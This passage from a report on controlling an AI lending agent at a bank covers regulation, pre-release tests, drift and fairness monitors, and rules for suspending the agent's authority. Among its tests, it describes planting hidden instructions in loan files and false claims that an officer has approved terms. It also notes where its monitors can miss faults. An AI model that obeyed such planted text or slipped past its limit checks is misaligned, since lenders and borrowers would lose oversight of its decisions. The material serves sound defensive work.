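The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It is aimed at banks permitted to calculate their regulatory capital with internal models, so it wouldn't formally apply to a lender like the bakery's. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so an agent's decision to approve or refuse could count, whereas the US definition requires a quantitative estimate. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying relevant parts of their controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect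 business decisions. A single $50,000 limit is probably too simple to qualify, but the full set of rules in an enforcement point might.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model names AI and machine-learning methods and refers to "results" where the US agencies refer to estimates, so it probably covers agents. The guideline applies to federally regulated institutions of every size but sets lower expectations for those with smaller risks.

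Singapore took a third route in November 2025, when the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that don't depend on how "model" is defined and that explicitly include generative AI and agents. The consultation closed in January 2026, and the proposal gave institutions 12 months to adjust once the guidelines were final. Institutions would judge how material each use of AI is by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. For the bakery's lender, a ceiling would reduce the impact and an officer's review would reduce the reliance, but neither would make the agent less complex.

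A bank that runs the same lending agent in New York and Toronto could therefore find that the agent counts as a model in one city but not in the other. The simplest course is to list the agent in a single inventory for all locations, rather than keep two, and record which local rules apply to it.

### Should the US guidance have excluded agents?

The best argument for the exclusion is that the technology changes faster than the agencies can write guidance. The sources in CNA's June report worried that formal guidance could soon be out of date, and Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says regulators have signalled that definitive guidance is impractical for this reason. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years, but detailed instructions written in April 2026 for validating agents might have been out of date within one, and banks would have kept following them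 because examiners did.

The established methods also fit agents badly. A bank can test a model that predicts a 4% default rate by comparing the estimate with actual defaults, but an agent that requests a document, reads a policy and then approves a loan produces no estimate to compare. If the agencies had simply included agents, a bank might have validated one number and believed that it had checked the whole system.

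Other rules still apply despite the exclusion. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use, and lending, consumer-protection and safety rules apply to a bank's decisions whatever software makes them.

The objection is that much of model risk management doesn't depend on the technology. Keeping an inventory, naming an owner, controlling changes and having someone independent challenge the work are as useful for an agent as for a credit score. The agencies could have applied those practices to agents in April and left validation methods for later. The OCC's November framework does roughly this, but only as a resource for its own examiners, so banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have no equivalent from their regulators.

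The exclusion may also give banks a perverse incentive. Suppose the bakery's lender retired its credit model and had the agent judge each borrower's chance of default from the documents. The lender would have replaced a tested statistical estimate with a less predictable one, yet on a literal reading the guidance would no longer cover the decision. Few banks would probably do this just to avoid validation, since the guidance isn't binding, but the prospect of less paperwork might influence a project manager choosing between the two designs.

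Some bankers may also have taken the footnote for relief. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the agencies left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about lending, and most people had not yet used a chatbot in 2021, but it is a reminder that people other than supervisors can hold a bank to account.

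On balance, the agencies had good reason not to prescribe how to validate an agent, but much less reason to leave agents out of the inventory. The bakery's lender can correct for that omission with little effort by giving the agent its own entry, which lists its owner, version history and limits. The entry will also have to record whether those limits work, which the lender can't learn from the April guidance or the November framework.

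## Testing the controls and watching them in use

The bakery's lender can record a $50,000 ceiling in its inventory, but it won't know whether the software refuses a $50,001 loan until someone tests it. Testing should begin on a copy of the system with invented borrowers. The agent should then process real applications without the power to act on them, and finally lend small amounts of real money.

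### Seven tests on a copy of the system

Testers should send most of their proposals straight to the enforcement point. If every proposal has to come from the agent, the agent may never propose $60,000, and a missing check on that amount would go unnoticed until a different model proposes it. Testers should also run a smaller set of applications through the whole system to confirm that its parts work together.

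The order runs from simple arithmetic to tests that involve staff, because there is no point in testing split requests if the software can't add up a single one:

1. Amounts around each limit. For a borrower with no debt, the software should approve $49,999 and $50,000 and escalate $50,001. With $11.87 million already committed under the rolling ceiling, $30,000 should pass and $30,001 shouldn't. Testers also check that a loan drops out of the total after five working days, including when a public holiday falls in between.
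2. Simultaneous requests. With $50,000 left under the rolling ceiling, 100 copies of the agent each propose a $30,000 loan at once, and exactly one should succeed. A timing fault that appears in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of showing up if testers repeat this 300 times.
3. Split requests. One owner seeks $200,000 as four loans, through four companies, as a loan plus a higher credit limit, and through two different agents. In each case, the owner should get no more than $50,000 without an officer's approval.
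4. Planted conflicts. Staff copy files that officers found sound and alter them so that deposits fall 17%, 18% or 19% short of declared revenue. They remove a bank statement from some copies and hide instructions to the agent in others. The unaltered files go in too, to count needless escalations. Somebody who didn't write the triggers should choose the alterations.
5. Requests to change terms. Testers ask for a payment holiday in hundreds of ways, including angrily, in Spanish, and with a false claim that an officer has already agreed. They then look for changes in the ledger and promises in the agent's replies.
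6. Loss of the enforcement point. Testers cut it off before, during and after an approval. The agent's approvals should stop while officers carry on lending. After the restart, the ledger should hold one copy of each loan and agree with the running total.
7. A timed shutdown. Testers introduce a fault without telling the staff who monitor the agent and time how long they take to notice it, report it, assess it and stop the agent. At least one drill should start on a Friday afternoon.

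If a test fails, the developers fix the problem and the testers start again from the beginning, since a repair can break something that worked before.

The measures that De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose include whether a limit held, how far a breach went over it, how long the breach lasted, how often the controls stopped something harmless, and what share of actions passed through the checks. The bakery's lender can measure that share by looking for each agent-approved loan from the ledger in the enforcement point's log, since a loan with no entry took a route that nobody tested.

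### Real applications without real loans

In the next stage, the agent makes a decision on each live application, but only the officers' decisions take effect. The enforcement point checks each of the agent's proposals as usual but sends nothing to the ledger or the borrower. It still has to add the agent's hypothetical loans to the rolling total, or the trial will never reach the ceiling. Officers shouldn't see the agent's decisions, because the lender needs their independent judgement for comparison.

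Four weeks would produce 4,000 pairs of decisions, each with one from the agent and one from an officer. If the two disagree in 8% of the pairs, other officers can review those 320 cases without knowing which decision came from the agent. At 45 minutes a case, the review would take two people four weeks. They should also review some of the cases on which the agent and the first officer agreed, because both may have missed a forged statement.

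This trial can't show how people would respond to the agent. Brokers have no reason to adapt to a trigger that delays nobody, and no borrower relies on a message the agent didn't send. The trial also leaves a gap in the repayment data, because if an officer refuses an applicant the agent would have approved, the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

A limited release fills part of the gap. The lender could use the $1 million starting ceiling suggested earlier, which allows 33 average loans in five working days. It could choose at random which applications the agent handles, because good results on hand-picked easy ones would reveal little about the rest. At this scale, one officer has time to review every approval before the money goes out. The lender can then raise the ceiling in steps, perhaps to $3 million and $6 million, before allowing the full $11.9 million.

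### What a clean result proves

Suppose 3,000 trials produce no breach. The system may still have a fault that is too rare to have appeared. If the true chance of a breach is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system breaches no limits in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach rate is about 0.1%. A system that breached a limit in 0.1% of cases would have about a one-in-20 chance of passing this test. At 1,000 applications a week, it would produce about one breach a week.

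| Trials without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate | What the bound allows at 1,000 applications a week |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Ten breaches a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every ten weeks |
| 156,000 | 0.002% | One a year |

Large numbers of trials can also be misleading. If testers create 3,000 files by rewording 30 originals, the result may be worth little more than 30 independent trials, which give an upper bound of 9.5%. The calculation covers only cases like those in the test, and a fraudster will look for cases the testers left out.

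Counting trials is mostly a waste of effort for fixed code. Software that compares an amount with $50,000 always gives the same answer for the same amount, so testing three amounts around the ceiling and reading the code carefully is more informative than testing 3,000 random amounts. Counting trials is more useful for parts of the system that rely on a language model, such as those that extract figures from a bank statement or reply to a borrower.

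It also assumes that testers recognise every failure. Suppose officers find nothing wrong with the 99 loans the agent approves in its first three weeks. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3.0%, just below the 3.2% at which a review pays for itself. But if officers catch only half of the agent's errors, the true rate could be as high as 6%, and the lender needs six weeks without a detected error, rather than three, to bring the upper bound down to 3.0%.

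### Six measures to watch

Once the agent is lending, the lender needs a few measures that staff look at every week, and regular drills to time a shutdown:

| Measure | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted breaches | Proposals over a limit in the enforcement point's log | Zero may mean that the log has stopped working |
| Missed escalations | Officers' checks on a random 5% of approvals that no trigger flagged | Rare misses take months to appear |
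| Needless escalations | Escalated cases in which the officer found no problem | A hurried officer may have overlooked one |
| Reviewer reversals | How often officers overrule the agent | A fall may mean a better agent or less careful officers |
| Clustering below a ceiling | Requests for $45,000 to $50,000, compared with those just above and with earlier months | A popular oven may happen to cost $48,000 |
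| Time to halt | Unannounced drills | A test on a quiet day may be too easy |

The random checks are too slow to use alone. They cover about 30 approvals a week, so if 1% of approvals contain a missed conflict and officers catch half of those they see, the checks will find one about every seven weeks. The lender should therefore keep adding invented applications with known errors to the live queue, marked so that the payments system can't pay them. If the share that the triggers catch falls from nine in ten to five in ten, staff will know within a week or two.

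Planted errors also help explain why officers are overruling the agent less often. If the officers still catch half of the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If they now catch only a fifth, they have probably stopped looking closely.

The lender must also decide how large a change should set off an alarm. If each measure followed a bell curve and staff checked all six weekly, an alarm set at two standard deviations above normal would go off by chance about seven times a year. At three standard deviations, false alarms would come once every two or three years, but real faults would take longer to set off an alarm.

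### Watching the mix of decisions

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose comparing the whole mix of an agent's decisions with the mix that the lender expects. Their indicator is:

M₂ = 1 − D ÷ log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. M₂ equals 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose the agent normally approves 50% of applications, escalates 35% and refuses 15% under the fixed eligibility rules. If escalations fall to 20% and refusals double to 30%, M₂ drops only to about 0.97. Chance variation among 1,000 decisions would rarely take it below 0.99, so even a drop this small can signal a real change, and the lender has to set the alarm from its own normal weeks.

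The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In the runs with a fault, the mix of harmless actions changed before the prohibited action became common. M₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only the prohibited action. Both monitors had a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The scenario favoured M₂ because the harmless changes lasted 70 steps before the prohibited action began to increase. A fault that started with the prohibited action would give no such warning. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the scenario deliberately, and they want field trials to compare M₂ with simpler methods of detecting change. They also warn that M₂ can miss harm that leaves the monitored mix unchanged.

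### A fault that barely changed the totals

Aldridge and Krawciw simulated a fault of that kind in a fraud model. The model screens 500 batches of 1,000 payments, and about 4% of the payments are fraudulent. Three in ten payments belong to a marked segment that stands in for a protected group and is unrelated to fraud. Declining a legitimate payment costs a tenth as much as missing a fraud, so the model declines any payment with a predicted fraud probability above about 9.1%.

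At batch 300, retraining makes the model overestimate the risk of payments from the marked segment. The simulation then adjusts the model so that it declines the same overall share of payments as before, which is standard practice after retraining.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All payments declined | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Fraud loss per payment, if a missed fraud costs 1 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
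| Legitimate payments declined, marked segment | 11.2% | 25.4% |
| Legitimate payments declined, everyone else | 11.2% | 5.3% |

A manager who looked only at the first two rows would see nothing wrong.

The monitor that Aldridge and Krawciw propose measures how confident the model is when it is wrong. For each wrong decision, it divides the cost of the mistake by the gap between the predicted and actual costs of declining the payment. If the model declines a legitimate payment with a predicted fraud probability of 10%, just over the threshold, the ratio is 0.91. At a predicted probability of 30%, the ratio is 0.30. A fall in the ratio across all mistakes therefore suggests that the model is becoming more confident when it is wrong.

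The overall ratio fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and set off its alarm 13 batches after the fault began. The alarms for the total cost of mistakes, the share of payments declined and the fraud loss never went off in the remaining 200 batches. Nobody had to specify which segment the monitor should examine, and staff could then break down the results to find out who was affected.

In repeated simulations, the average delay was 18 batches with the alarm set at three standard deviations and 35 at four. The monitor also missed 17% of faults when the bias was a third weaker. The experiment used only invented data, so these figures don't predict performance at a real bank.

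The method would be hard to use for the bakery's loan. Its lender would need 13 weeks of applications to fill thirteen batches, and the monitor can't classify a decision as a mistake until it has the outcome. Aldridge and Krawciw expect to wait weeks for customers to report fraudulent payments, but defaults take months to appear, and wrongful refusals may never be discovered.

A single batch would reveal a gap between 25% and 5%, but only if someone compared the two segments. The lender should therefore compare refusals, escalations and waiting times across groups it can identify from its files, such as new and established businesses, customers of different banks, and applicants with long and short credit histories. Officers should also reassess a random sample of refusals.

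### Equal treatment of unequal evidence

A thin credit file contains few past loans and payments, so any estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness is less certain. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample to the idea that a system must be fair if each part of it passes a fairness check. Every component in their example scores applicants in the same way:

Score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

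Here λ (lambda) is the component's aversion to uncertainty, and the estimate includes a random error that averages zero. The component approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Its own check requires the same decision for any two applicants with the same score in the same circumstances.

A florist and a bakery might be equally creditworthy, both at 0.60. The florist has borrowed for ten years and has an uncertainty of 0.30, while the bakery's file is thin and has an uncertainty of 0.65. If the component subtracts λ times the uncertainty, and λ is 0.3, the florist scores 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 and the bakery scores 0.60 − 0.195 = 0.405. With a threshold of 0.45, the component approves the florist and refuses the bakery. It passes its check because the two scores differ, and every other component in the system can pass in the same way. Across many applicants, the group with thin files gets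 fewer loans even though its members are just as likely to repay.

The earlier simulation, in which the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, used these two levels of uncertainty. Its 200 components started with λ at about 0.3 and raised it over 400 rounds in response to a shared signal about losses. Each increase put the thin-file group at a greater disadvantage. Doubling λ to 0.6, for example, doubles the difference between the bakery's score and the florist's from 0.105 to 0.21.

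The monitor that held the gap near five points reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction in proportion to the excess. The simulation assumed no delay in measuring the gap and left out what the intervention would cost a business.

A lender could reply that caution about thin files is reasonable because an uncertain estimate can be expensive. The example lender earns $900 on a good $30,000 loan and loses $18,000 on a default. The counterexample doesn't refute this, since it shows only that the components' checks can't establish that the overall result is fair. But the lender could often do better by reducing the uncertainty than by penalising it. If a year of statements directly from the bakery's bank cut the uncertainty from 0.65 to 0.40, the bakery's score would rise to 0.48 and it would get the loan.

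### Limits that make some applicants wait

Conflict triggers can disadvantage the same applicants even if the reviewing officers are fair. A new business may use its owner's personal account, take cash or have only one tax return, so its records are more likely to conflict. The triggers for missing data and unfamiliar cases will probably flag many of the same businesses.

Suppose a quarter of honest applicants have thin files. The lender's revenue trigger could flag 14% of them and 2% of the others, and the overall false-alarm rate would still be the 5% the lender intended. Thin-file applicants would be seven times as likely to wait for an officer. If officers wrongly refuse 5% of the sound applications they review, 0.7% of honest thin-file applicants would also lose their loan because of the trigger, compared with 0.1% of the rest.

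The ceilings can have a larger effect. To control fraud, the lender considered separate five-day ceilings of about $860,000 for new borrowers and $5.95 million for existing ones. If each group accounts for half of the 600 approvals in a week, the agent could approve only 28 of the 300 new borrowers. The other 91% would have to wait for an officer, compared with 34% of existing borrowers. The lower ceiling may still be justified, but the lender should compare the fraud it prevents with the delay it causes.

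The lender could reduce the delay by assigning more officers to new borrowers, or by letting the software request a second account's statements before it sends a case to a person. The lender could also set a separate revenue trigger for thin files, as suggested earlier for cash businesses. A higher trigger might let through more dishonest applicants, so staff should test it with planted conflicts first.

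### Disparate impact under Regulation B

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B recognised such claims through an "effects test". A practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a way that had a less unequal effect.

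The CFPB has now removed the effects test. Its rule was published on 22 April 2026 and has an effective date of 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The regulation, in CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB expects lenders' compliance costs to fall, but it had no data to quantify the savings. According to GAO, the bureau also accepted that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

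Intentional discrimination is still illegal in both business and consumer lending. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center article opposing the change, quotes the new official comment. The comment still covers neutral criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic if the lender designs or applies them to favour or disfavour people on that basis. The duty to send adverse-action notices hasn't changed either.

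The new comment could complicate attempts to help applicants with thin files. A lender can easily defend a separate revenue trigger for cash businesses if it improves accuracy. If the lender chose the same trigger to help a particular ethnic group, a regulator might argue that it was an intentional proxy. Staff should therefore record the evidence on accuracy before making the change, and a lawyer should review it.

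The courts may strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, predicts an appeal, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. NCLC argues the opposite because the Act uses wording that the Court has already read broadly in employment law. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October, which Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The amended rule was still in effect on 8 November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

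Federal and state enforcement are also diverging. On 7 August, the Federal Trade Commission said it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. A week earlier, Illinois had enacted a law on lending criteria that have a discriminatory effect. From 1 January 2027, it will prohibit them unless they are necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest that a less discriminatory practice couldn't serve. Mondaq's *FTC v. Illinois* covers both changes. In September, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, said in joint guidance that disparate-impact claims remain enforceable, according to National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers*. State rules also face challenges, and a mortgage trade group has sued to block New Jersey's.

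The availability of a federal disparate-impact claim can also depend on a loan's collateral. NCLC points out that these claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for loans secured by a home. The bakery's unsecured loan isn't covered, but a loan secured by its owner's house might be.

A lender that operates in several states would therefore be unwise to stop measuring unequal effects. It can also use the same figures to find creditworthy borrowers it is losing. It needs to collect the data carefully, because Regulation B restricts what a lender can ask about protected characteristics. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* refers to an exception for self-tests. The lender can also compare thin and thick credit files, since the length of a credit history isn't a protected characteristic.

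### Raising, cutting and suspending authority

The lender should decide in advance how each bad result will affect the agent's authority, because managers will be tempted to wait for more data during a busy week.

| Event | Immediate change | Condition for restoring authority |
|---|---|---|
| A loan above a limit reaches the ledger | Suspend all the agent's approvals | Staff find the cause and repeat all seven tests |
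| Attempted breaches rise well above normal | Halve the rolling ceiling | An independent reviewer explains the rise |
| A drill takes seven working days to halt the agent, not five | Cut the five-day ceiling from $11.9 million to $8.5 million | A new unannounced drill takes five days or less |
| Refusals rise sharply in one group | Send all the agent's refusals to officers | Officers reassess a sample and staff correct any fault |
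| The underlying model changes | Return to the trial without real loans | The new version passes the tests and a limited release |

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe a similar sequence of responses, which starts with closer monitoring and moves to reduced authority, isolation from live systems and finally shutdown. The response to an ambiguous signal can start with closer monitoring. A loan above a limit should lead directly to suspension, because it means a control has failed and the lender doesn't yet know how many other loans got through.

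Managers may put off suspending the agent because replacing it takes so much staff time. If the agent normally approves 397 loans a week, officers would have to take over about 298 hours of reviews, or the work of ten people. The lender needs to arrange for the extra staff before release, perhaps by training people from other departments, and to decide which applicants should wait if there still aren't enough officers. A borrower who needs money for Friday's payroll should come before one who plans to buy an oven in the spring.

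Raising an agent's authority should be slower. In addition to the earlier requirements of stress tests, reversibility and an expiry date, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would require stable conditions, a fresh assessment before renewal and, for important changes, independent validation. For the bakery's lender, a higher ceiling might lapse after a year. Independence matters because an institution that evaluates its own controls has an incentive to find that they work, a problem the researchers acknowledge in their own proposal. An outside assessor could choose some of the test cases and keep them from the developers until test day.

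### When the underlying model changes

The lender can't respond to a model change it doesn't know about. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that suppliers identify the model and version behind every response in live use. The enforcement point can log that identifier with each proposal and refuse any version the lender hasn't tested. If a supplier replaces the model overnight, applications go to officers in the morning, because the old model's test results don't cover the new one.

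Staff first repeat the seven tests, then run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 saved applications. They should compare the decisions one by one. If the new version refuses 15 applicants the old one approved and approves 15 the old one refused, the totals will be identical, but officers will have 30 changed decisions to read. Staff should also compare escalations for thin and thick credit files, because a model that is better overall may be worse at reading the records of small cash businesses.

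The new version then goes through the trial without real loans, followed by the limited release, and the old version stays available in case the new one fails. This second round can be shorter if few decisions changed and the officers agree with those that did. But the old version's repayment record is not evidence about loans that only the new version would make.

Suppliers sometimes retire a model on a fixed date, so the lender should start testing its replacement well before then. If the supplier retires the old model before staff finish testing the new one, the agent's ceiling drops to zero, and officers decide the applications until the new model passes.
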